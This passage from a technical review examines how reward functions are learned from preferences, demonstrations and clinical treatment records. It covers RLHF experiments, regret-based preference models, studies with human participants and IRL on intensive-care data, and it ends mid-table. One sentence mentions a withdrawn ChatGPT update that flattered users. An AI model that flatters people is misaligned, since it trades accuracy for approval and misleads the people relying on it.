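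Demonstrations can also improve the learned reward directly. In a 2024 experiment on film reviews, Li and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. AIHF scored higher on the true reward than the other methods at almost every KL divergence. Its learned reward also gave the final model's reviews a distribution of scores close to the true one, while the staged pipeline's reward matched poorly. The test favoured a method that uses demonstrations to fit the reward, because the demonstrations came from a model trained on the true reward and Li and colleagues chose them to be better than the comparison data.

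Developers can avoid a learned reward for correctness when a program can check the answer. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained its R1 models this way on mathematics and programming problems in 2025. The version trained only on such rules wrote poorly and mixed languages because the rules did not cover readability, so DeepSeek added imitation and preference learning to fix this. VARL, a 2026 method, combines checkable rewards with a discriminator trained on demonstrations to preserve qualities that the checks omit. These methods are of limited use for treatment advice, because a program can seldom verify the answer. User approval does not replace such a check, as OpenAI found with the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025.

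### From pooled data to one professional

None of these experiments tried to recover the preferences of one identified person. Anthropic's comparisons pool many annotators, whose combined preferences can form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent. A method that learns pairwise preferences without assuming a single reward can represent the cycle, but not any one person's ranking.

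The experiments with model-written data have a different limitation, which is that the demonstrator did not judge the results. GPT-5.1's answers for children reflect its own standard for what suits a child, while Gemini's verdicts measure how well the results meet Gemini's standard. Win rates could therefore be high even if the reward captured only standards common to most language models and missed whatever is particular to the demonstrator. PARED does show that separate rewards can guide one model towards two distinct styles, which a system serving several clinicians would need.

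A single professional also supplies far less data. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A clinician would need about 33 hours to make that many comparisons at one minute each. A reward with a few named features should need less data, but even PARED's smaller experiment used 250 written answers per audience. Writing that many would take the clinician more than 40 hours at ten minutes each.

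## Experiments with human participants

Experiments with human participants can show whether people answer as the choice models assume, which simulated teachers cannot. A few of these experiments also test whether people like or trust a system built to match them.

### Summed reward or regret

Researchers usually model comparisons by assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge how good the decisions were. Suppose a delivery van loses a dollar with every move until it reaches its destination. One clip shows two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away from it. The van loses two dollars in each clip, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer the first.

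Knox and colleagues measure the quality of the decisions by regret, the amount by which a course of events falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V* and Q* are the values when every later decision is the best one. The van that moves towards its destination has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two dollars and needs two more to get back. The probability of preferring a clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the reward. For the two vans this gives 98 per cent.

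To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants practised the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. Because they had taught everyone the same rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for each pair.

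They scored the models by the logistic loss on answers not used for fitting. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. The two models thus gave the participants' actual answers a typical probability of about 54 and 57 per cent respectively. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could answer "same" and neither model allows for ties. When the difference in summed reward was held constant, participants still tended to favour the van that had improved its position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

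The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this test, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policies did worse than random driving.

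The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by designing a game in which bad moves were obvious but the best move often wasn't. An experienced clinician may recognise good decisions about common illnesses but not about rare ones.

In the treat-or-observe example, the models predict different preferences when a clinician compares two patients who are still unwell after a month, only one of whom was treated. She prefers the treated course 38 per cent of the time if she judges by summed reward, but 58 per cent if she judges by regret, because treating was the better decision even though it did not work. If she judges by regret and developers assume summed reward, they will infer that the reward for treating is 0.32 higher than for observing, when it is 0.5 lower.

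*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the general form of this mistake. The developers recover the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is 0 for treating and −0.32 for observing. The advantage is the true reward shaped with Φ = V*, so a planner that uses it as the reward will give the right advice in the original clinic but the wrong advice after resistance develops.

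### Changing how people answer

Developers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of fitting the model to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, trained participants to judge by one of the two, or changed only the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The corresponding control groups saw no numbers, had no such training or answered a neutral question.

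| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The significance tests compare individual answers, and each person in the smaller groups gave about 50. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the results for groups of nine or ten are less certain than the tests suggest. The display experiment is the strongest evidence, but developers could not use its method in practice because they would already need to know the reward function.

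Training for regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because it was tiring. Participants had to learn a calculation and then the new game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward. They also had less room to change, because in the new game the untrained group's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of those trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

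Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by summed reward learned to do so, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that summed-reward comparisons do not determine a constant added to the reward, and this constant can make a van avoid its destination.

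Changing the question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The wording was meant to make them consider where the van ended up as well as the cost of getting there. Their answers did not shift significantly towards that kind of judgement, but they did move significantly closer to the regret model.

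These experiments could hold people's aims fixed because the researchers supplied the rewards. A hospital training a clinician would not know her values, so it could not easily tell whether the training had changed how she expresses them or replaced them with a rule. She might also change her answers of her own accord. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A clinician might similarly give the answer that guidelines recommend even when she would treat the patient differently.

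### Teaching a robot arm

The best direct evidence from real people on combining demonstrations with comparisons comes from Bıyık and colleagues, who tested DemPref on the arm of a Fetch robot. Fifteen people, six of whom had worked with robots before, taught the robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its hand low. Each person used Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, which they gave by steering the arm from a keyboard, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because the two systems had learned about equally well from them in simulation.

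The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched the real arm attempt the task in a rearranged setting. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use that system again. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level.

The IRL robot often failed, in several cases because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. This did little harm in the training layout, but in one test layout, where the obstacle was closer to the arm, the robot did not try to reach the goal. Participants had also found the arm hard to steer with the keyboard, so their demonstrations reflected that difficulty as well as their preferences.

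Participants did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). DemPref took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited about 11 minutes in total for all 15. Some questions were hard to answer because this version did not account for whether a person could tell the options apart.

In a second study, Bıyık and colleagues compared this version with the rule that avoids such questions. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing machine, and 12 answered questions about the Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. Participants rated the second rule's questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had first asked everyone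 to rank the features by importance, so the answers may have been more consistent than those of unprepared users.

In the first study, people preferred one demonstration and 15 comparisons to five demonstrations. No group used comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show that the demonstration helped. Only simulations tested that, and in them a single demonstration typically reduced the number of questions needed by 10 to 25. The participants were also all assigned the same goal, so their ratings are better evidence that the robot learned the task than that it learned what each person wanted.

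### Asking the same question again

A developer who asks each question only once assumes that the person would give the same answer next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, all recruited online. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

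Three of the repeated pairs were easy. For example, almost everyone gave the kidney to a patient who would gain 20 years of life rather than to one who would gain 5, had waited less time and had no dependants. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependant and had waited 5 years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited 3 years and could work longer hours afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

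In the second study, participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the divisive ones. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult and on those that took them longer. Across both studies, participants departed from their usual choice on divisive pairs 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, but this rate varied widely between people.

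The softmax predicts some of this inconsistency when options are close in value. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, and the models' predictions differed significantly between sessions. People may therefore have changed how they weighed the features, which a single reward function with random errors would not capture. The evidence for such changes is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency, because models fitted to 60 answers will differ somewhat even if the person's values stay the same.

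For a hospital, these figures limit how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose a clinician makes her usual choice 86 per cent of the time on a difficult pair. A program that always predicts that choice will be wrong 14 per cent of the time. Developers who ask her once and treat that answer as her usual choice will be wrong equally often. If they ask on three separate days and take the majority answer, their error rate falls to about 5 per cent, provided that the answers are independent.

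Most people were also firmer in their choices than the pooled figure of 53 per cent suggests. As with the divided clinicians, fitting a model to the pooled answers would make disagreement between people look like near-indifference. The estimated reward difference would be about 0.1, whereas someone who makes the same choice 86 per cent of the time has a difference of about 1.8 in one direction or the other.

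Repeating questions can show that a person is inconsistent, but not why. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) instead interviewed people about kidney allocation. The interviewers asked participants to imagine themselves as decision-makers who were also recommending a policy for future cases. Each participant then chose between the patients in three pairs designed to set ethical values against each other. Three choices are far too few to fit a reward function, but in an interview people can explain which features they considered and whether they were weighing them at all. For example, someone who gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life, and considers dependants only to break a tie, is not using the weighted sum that most of these methods assume.

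The choices were mostly hypothetical and made by members of the public, who would not have to face the patient. Clinicians who make such decisions regularly may be more consistent, or may simply have learned a rule.

### Patients who keep or miss appointments

*Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) applied maximum-entropy IRL to records of 1,026 patients' dealings with an immunology clinic in Brisbane between 2015 and 2018, to find out whether patients preferred appointments in person or by video. The study analysed past records and was not an experiment, but the choices had real consequences for the patients who made them.

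The model has two states for an upcoming appointment, one for each format, and three for leaving the clinic: discharge, admission to hospital and removal from the list. The patient either attends or misses each appointment. Clinic experts estimated the transition probabilities, putting the chance of leaving the clinic at 15 per cent after an attended appointment and 55 per cent after a missed one.

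The researchers restricted the weights to between −1 and 1, and the fitted values were −0.76 for an in-person appointment and −0.71 for a video appointment. Both are negative, which suggests that patients wanted to finish with the clinic, and the difference suggests a slight preference for video. A separate survey, in which people chose between hypothetical appointments, also found a general preference for video. The survey and the records together support this preference better than either does alone, but there are several reasons to doubt the inference from the records.

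The clinic chose the appointment format, and patients chose only whether to attend, so their preference has to be inferred from attendance. The experts estimated that 95 per cent of patients started with an in-person appointment, which leaves only about 50 who started by video. The result also depends on the experts' transition probabilities, and there is no theoretical guarantee that small errors in these will have small effects.

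The model's predictions don't fit the preference well either. It predicted that patients were about 2 per cent more likely to miss a video appointment than one in person, while an earlier logistic regression on the same data found the opposite. Snoswell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results agree with evidence that offering video reduces missed appointments.

The strongest apparent preference came from the eight private patients, whose weights were −1.00 for in-person appointments and −0.29 for video. The model gave the in-person weight a margin of error of zero, but only because the weight had reached the lowest value allowed. Snoswell and colleagues advise caution about such small groups. They also point out that the model doesn't account for the time between appointments, so it treats a wait of one week the same as a wait of six months.

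### Matching an AI system to a medic

The closest test in decision support is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It concerns battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Its hypothesis is that, when experts disagree, people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their way of deciding (DARPA, *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*).

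Researchers first had to measure a medic's way of deciding. The attributes they used were not a standard list, and DARPA was still looking for others that would predict trust. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of conference slides, report results for four:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone favours patients who are not to blame for the situation.
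- **Affiliation focus:** how far she favours patients from her own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far she puts her own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay:** how far she would look for more casualties instead of treating those she has found.

The study recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, mostly combat medics, and reports results for up to 64. Each participant made decisions in triage scenarios that revealed her attributes. She then saw decisions by several AI systems, including one configured to resemble her, one configured to differ from her, and a baseline with neither configuration. She rated her trust in each system and chose which she would rather delegate to. An alignment score measured how closely each system's decisions matched hers.

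| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, systems matched on one attribute | r = 0.22 | 189 ratings by 63 people |
| Trust, systems matched on several attributes | r = 0.23 | 256 ratings by 64 people |
| Choosing the aligned system over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75 | 256 observations |
| Forced choices won by the aligned system | 85% | Aligned system against baseline |

All the relationships with alignment were statistically significant, but the correlations with trust are small. Squaring them shows that alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplies the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75 (the odds ratio), which would raise an even chance to 73 per cent. The practical size of this effect depends on the units of the alignment score, which the slides don't give.

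The 85 per cent is compatible with the correlation of 0.22, although it looks much more impressive. Trust ratings also depend on how people use the scale and on their general attitude to AI, and these differences matter less when each person compares two systems directly. A forced choice also doesn't let people reject both systems, so the figure doesn't show that medics would delegate any of their decisions. DARPA's original plan included a stronger comparison, in which triage professionals would judge decisions without knowing whether an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm or a human had made them (DARPA, 2022). The slides report no result for the human.

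The AI systems may also have differed from one another more than medics do. McVay et al. found that the gap in alignment between aligned and baseline systems exceeded the variation in people's attribute scores. Medics may notice that gap more easily than the difference between a system matched to them and one matched to a colleague.

These systems were language models steered towards target values of the attributes, and they did not use IRL. The researchers, not an algorithm, decided which attributes mattered. The alignment score measured agreement between decisions, so a program that copied a medic's choices might score just as well. The result is therefore evidence for matching people's decisions but not for inferring a reward function from them. If a medic trusts systems that decide as she does, behaviour cloning might earn her trust with less effort.

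The programme has also produced peer-reviewed papers. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, a four-page paper by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), appeared at an IEEE conference. A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), reports the relationship named in its title. Independent groups should still repeat the work, because two of the eight researchers named on the slides work for Kitware, which builds the aligned systems. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* also claims higher trust ratings than the baseline.

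McVay and colleagues tested whether the attribute scores predicted behaviour in virtual reality, because decisions on a screen may not predict what a medic does when she can move around and someone is shooting. They report effects on the order of treatment, evacuation, the labelling of casualties, movement near patients and responses to threats. They give no numbers, so readers cannot tell how well the scores predict such behaviour.

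UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has run trials of the same idea with DARPA. According to Pathfinder International, participants faced mass-casualty scenarios at a desk and in virtual reality. They were asked whether they would delegate to a decision-maker, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. This order usefully separates trust in the decisions from attitudes to AI.

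A medic's trust in a system does not make the system's decisions good. The programme deliberately studies cases without an agreed right answer, so its trust ratings cannot show whether patients would do better. If a medic strongly favours her own unit, a system well aligned with her will favour it too, and she may trust it for that reason, though the wounded from other units would have cause to object. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation has to weigh shared values against the accuracy of the system's beliefs and the actions it can take. A system that shares a medic's priorities but misjudges who is bleeding internally could be a worse choice than one with slightly different priorities and better judgement.

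## Studies of recorded clinical decisions

Treatment records contain decisions with real consequences, which most experiments lack. But researchers cannot observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment, and they don't know the true reward function. They can check whether the inferred reward predicts what clinicians did, or whether patients did better when they received the treatment it favors, but both checks provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

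Most of the studies below use versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, so a method that succeeds in all of them may still have learned practices specific to that hospital.

### Early studies in intensive care

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) asked what clinicians weigh when deciding how much sedative to give a ventilated patient and when to stop ventilation. They used 707 admissions of patients who received the sedative propofol, 566 for fitting and 141 for testing. They described each patient by 13 features at ten-minute intervals, interpolating between measurements. At each step, the clinician could choose whether to ventilate the patient and which of four levels of sedation to give.

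The researchers wrote a reward with seven terms, based on a Pennsylvania hospital's guidelines, and inferred only its weights. They first tried to match the clinicians' feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng had done, but the procedure never converged. They attributed this to features tied to the length of stay and the number of intubations, which depend on bed shortages and the patient's situation as well as on clinical skill. Bayesian IRL did converge. The largest weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for vital signs within a normal range. The smallest, 0.02, was for putting a patient on the ventilator who had been off it. Such a low weight would be surprising if the clinicians wanted to avoid failed attempts at weaning.

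Even the meaning of the largest weight is unclear. Yu and colleagues describe it as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their published formula adds the term, and the weight cannot be negative. Unless the plus sign is a misprint, the reward increases the longer a patient stays on the ventilator.

On the test admissions, the policy trained on the inferred reward matched 53.9 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and a policy trained with all seven weights equal matched 53.5 per cent. The two sets of weights differ widely, so this check hardly supports one account of the clinicians' priorities over the other. Both policies matched more than 99 per cent of the ventilation decisions. However, the test admissions averaged more than 1,000 ten-minute steps each, and clinicians start or stop ventilation only a few times in a stay, so a program that always left the ventilator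 as it was would have scored about as well.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 study that used IRL to extract clinicians' goals in treating hypotension, or low blood pressure. For sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) inferred reward weights from the records of 14,012 patients. Some of the reward's features were chosen using a separate model that identified the measurements most closely related to death. This may produce a better treatment policy, but the reward then combines what clinicians seem to pursue with what predicts survival, so it is not a reliable description of the clinicians' values.

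### Learning from imperfect clinicians

Standard IRL assumes that clinicians mostly choose well. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead try to separate good decisions from bad ones before inferring a reward. They applied their five-step method to 12,305 patients with sepsis and 1,601 with type 2 diabetes. The sepsis decisions concern intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

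1. A rule flags poor decisions. The simpler sepsis rule flags a decision if, by the next four-hour interval, the patient's organ-failure score has risen, her lactate is high and rising, and her blood pressure is outside a narrow range.
2. Behaviour cloning on the flagged decisions produces a poor policy. Adversarial training on the other decisions produces a good one, using one network that encourages resemblance to the unflagged decisions and another that discourages resemblance to the flagged ones.
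3. Mixing the two policies' actions in equal parts produces a middling policy.
4. Each policy chooses treatments for the recorded states of a separate group of patients. A reward network then learns to score the good policy's choices above the middling policy's and those above the poor policy's, much as T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations.
5. Reinforcement learning on the records trains a final policy to maximise the learned reward.

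The rule in the first step flags decisions based on what happened next, so it can flag the best available treatment for a patient who was going to deteriorate anyway. Perera and colleagues therefore wrote a second sepsis rule, which flags a decision only if the patient did worse than average for patients in similar recorded states. This is fairer, but patients with similar records may still differ in ways the records don't capture.

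In the fourth step, all three policies choose treatments for the same recorded states, and their choices never change the patients' later states. The network therefore learns which treatments resemble unflagged decisions in a given state, but the ranking contains no evidence about what would have happened under a different treatment. Such a reward could fail in a hospital where patients respond differently to drugs, as a reward copied from the clinician's choice probabilities would. It also reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the flagging rule, and of the clinical experts who advised them, at least as much as those of the clinicians in the records.

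### Comparisons drawn from discharge summaries

Records seldom contain comparisons, because clinicians have no reason to write down which of two patients' courses of treatment went better. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) produced comparisons from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They applied their method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), to 25,370 intensive-care stays, including 3,877 in which the patient died.

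A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Patients who died scored 1 if they deteriorated rapidly and perhaps avoidably, and 2 if the decline was long or largely irreversible. Survivors scored 3, 4 or 5 depending on how well they recovered. The model also rated each summary's relevance to sepsis treatment, η, from 0 to 1. Any stay with a higher score then counted as preferred to a stay with a lower one. For a pair i and j whose scores differ by Δ, the reward network minimises

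Δ η_i η_j log(1 + exp(m₀ + αΔ − [R_i − R_j])),

where R is the total reward of a stay, and m₀ and α are constants. Without the first three factors and the margin m₀ + αΔ, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The factors give more weight to pairs with a large difference in score and relevant summaries. A pair scored 5 and 2, with relevance 0.9 and 0.8, counts more than eight times as much as a pair scored 5 and 4 with relevance 0.5 each. The margin demands a larger gap in reward when the gap in scores is larger.

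Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Their scores matched the model's 72 per cent of the time and each other's 74 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.910 and 0.917 respectively. For relevance, it was 0.661 and 0.684. The model therefore applied the scale about as consistently as a clinician would, although the scale made part of the task easy because it allows only two scores when a patient has died.

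Despite this agreement, the scores reflect the researchers' ranking of outcomes, which they set when they wrote the scale, rather than clinicians' preferences. The doctors who wrote the summaries each described one patient and didn't say that one course was better than another. The three reviewers applied the scale without being asked whether they agreed with it. For example, it ranks a prolonged death above a sudden one, which a clinician who has watched a patient suffer for weeks might reject. The scores also measure how patients fared rather than how good the decisions were, so a dying patient who receives excellent treatment is still given a 1 or a 2.

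The learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores on unseen stays. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and refitted the reward, it had almost no correlation with patients' outcomes, so the original reward had captured real information in the scores.

They then trained policies on this reward and on several others, including one based only on survival. For each stay, they measured the average distance between the doses a policy recommended and those the clinicians gave. They related this distance to the patient's outcome, adjusting for age, severity and other recorded factors. The table shows the change in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. "Support-free days" are days in the first week when the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

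| Outcome | CN-PR policy | Survival-reward policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Odds of death | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 0.99 |
| Fluid given every four hours | +61 ml | +18 ml | +15 ml |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the CN-PR policy recovered faster, and this association was stronger than the one for the survival-based policy. Closeness to either policy had about the same association with mortality. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, not proof that the CN-PR policy would help.

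The last column supports that caution. The random policy chose doses without regard to the patient, so distance from it should be unrelated to recovery. Tan and colleagues call its associations weak or inconsistent, but patients whose treatment was further from the random doses came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. That difference is more than half the size of the CN-PR result and far too large to be chance. It probably arises because random doses are usually well above zero, so they are far from the treatment of patients who needed none, and those patients tend to recover quickly. If distance from a random policy partly measures how ill patients are, despite the adjustments, distance from the CN-PR policy probably does too.

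The result for fluids is nearly guaranteed by what the CN-PR policy recommends. It recommends little or no treatment for less severe patients, so a clinician who departs from that recommendation must have given more.

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. A version of the reward that used only variables in both databases transferred without further fitting, and its correlation with mortality was −0.69. They retrained the policies on the Dutch data, and the CN-PR policy again had the strongest association with recovery. This is good evidence that the reward reflects more than the way one hospital writes its notes. Severity remains a problem, because doctors in Amsterdam also give more treatment to sicker patients.

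### Overrides as comparisons

A hospital that already uses a recommendation system can also get comparisons from clinicians' overrides. A clinician who rejects the system's advice and prescribes something else has chosen between two specific treatments for a real patient. This choice can count as a preference in Jeon and colleagues' framework, and *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed proposal for chronic disease. Overrides are common, and the paper cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study.

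The proposal reports no data. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, say it grew out of a live deployment and validation is under way. Their figures, such as 10,000 to 15,000 interactions per clinician in six months, are illustrative estimates.

They mainly argue that an override can have several causes, only one of which is disagreement about what is best for the patient.

| Cause | Example | What developers should change |
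|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she has not been taking her tablets, and the chart omits it | The description of the patient's state |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because of a high potassium level | The reward function |
| Workflow | The visit is too short to explain a new drug | Nothing; discard the override |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the clinic's rules |
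| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient instead | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians seldom record the cause of an override, so a classifier has to infer it from the alternative they chose, their past overrides and what their colleagues do.

To handle differences in skill, Singh and colleagues give each clinician a capability κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and let the rationality coefficient rise with it: β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ. They also weight each clinician's answers by κ when fitting the reward function. Suppose 70 per cent of clinicians have a κ of 0.2 and override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they lack the skill, while the skilled 30 per cent accept it. Without weighting, the fitted reward function would rate the drug as a poor choice, and the system would stop recommending it. Singh and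 colleagues call this suppression bias and say that the weighting corrects it.

The correction works only if the skilled clinicians outweigh the majority, which requires β₁ to be more than 2.5 times β₀ even if their κ is 1, the maximum. A harder problem is that nobody observes κ. The algorithm estimates it from how well the current reward function predicts a clinician's choices, then refits the reward function with the new weights. If it starts with equal weights, the first reward function will favour the choices of the 70 per cent. The skilled clinicians then receive low estimates of κ because they chose differently, and the next round gives them even less weight. Singh and colleagues propose basing the initial weights on credentials and experience, and rejecting any reward function whose preferred treatments are associated with worse outcomes. Both safeguards are sensible, but the second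 requires the developers to know what caused the outcomes.

Singh and colleagues also describe a failure that their method does not prevent. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so no new data can show that dropping it was a mistake.

### Unrecorded signs and constraints

The first cause in the table is a serious problem for every method that uses records, because a clinician's decisions can depend on things she observed that the data don't include. Suppose a drug helps most patients but harms those with crackles in the lungs, which the clinician hears through her stethoscope but does not enter in the chart. All the patients below look the same in the records, and she chooses by the softmax with β = 1.

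| Patients | Share of patients | Advantage of the drug over waiting | Share she treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without crackles | 40% | 4 | 98% |
| With crackles | 60% | −2 | 12% |
| All, as the records show them | 100% | 0.4 on average | 46% |

Developers who see only the last figure will infer that she values the drug 0.14 less than waiting, even though she gives it to nearly everyone who would benefit from it. A system that relied on this estimate would advise waiting for all these patients, losing the 1.43 per patient that her own decisions gain over always waiting.

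A constraint can have the same effect. Suppose she prefers a drug by 1, and so would choose it 73 per cent of the time, but it needs a specialist's approval that she can get for only half her patients. She will then use it for 37 per cent of them, and developers who infer her preference from the records will conclude that she dislikes it by 0.55. If the hospital logs approvals, the developers can correct this error more easily than the last one by leaving out the cases in which she had no choice.

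Payment is harder to classify. In Singh and colleagues' example, a clinic paid for each visit has an incentive to refer a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist even when the family doctor could start the drug. They make the reward function depend on the payment contract, which should improve predictions. But a reward function fitted to such a clinic's decisions may assign referrals a higher reward because they bring in income, and a system that maximised it would recommend referrals partly for that reason.

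### Mixtures of clinicians and rare treatments

Templin and colleagues note that IRL on records also assumes that the clinicians' behaviour reflects one coherent reward. Intensive-care records, however, combine the decisions of many people. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the situations in which clinicians treat low blood pressure very differently. Finding these situations would be a useful step before fitting any shared reward.

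If clinicians see different kinds of patients, their pooled records can also suggest a preference that none of them has. Suppose a night doctor gives a drug to 80 per cent of his patients and a day doctor gives it to 30 per cent of hers, both regardless of severity. If the night doctor sees 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, the pooled records show the drug going to 70 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild ones. An algorithm that isn't told who made each decision will infer that the doctors think the drug suits severe illness.

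Preferences about rarely used treatments are hard to estimate, even from a single clinician's decisions. Templin and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs sufficient coverage of expert decisions. If a clinician chose one treatment twice in 1,000 similar cases and another four times, a softmax model would score the second 0.69 higher than the first, a difference that depends on two patients. Perera and colleagues suggest that small numbers also explain why some of their sepsis recommendations for the most severely ill patients didn't show the expected relation to mortality.

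### Estimating how a new policy would perform

Before they test a learned policy on patients, developers want to know whether it would do better than the clinicians. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from the existing records. The basic method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. As Yu and Huang set it out, the weight of a patient's course up to step t is

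ω_t = Π π_new(a | s) / π_clin(a | s),

where the product runs over the decisions up to that step, π_new is the new policy and π_clin gives the clinicians' choice probabilities. The estimate is the average over patients of Σ ω_t γᵗ r_t.

If the new policy would choose a treatment twice as often as clinicians do, each patient who received it gets a weight of two. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the state includes everything relevant. But the weights multiply at every decision, and Tan and colleagues' data cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, or 18 decisions. The table shows what happens with 25,370 stays of that length when the new policy always recommends one particular treatment.

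| Chance that clinicians give the recommended treatment at each step | Patients treated as recommended throughout | Weight of each |
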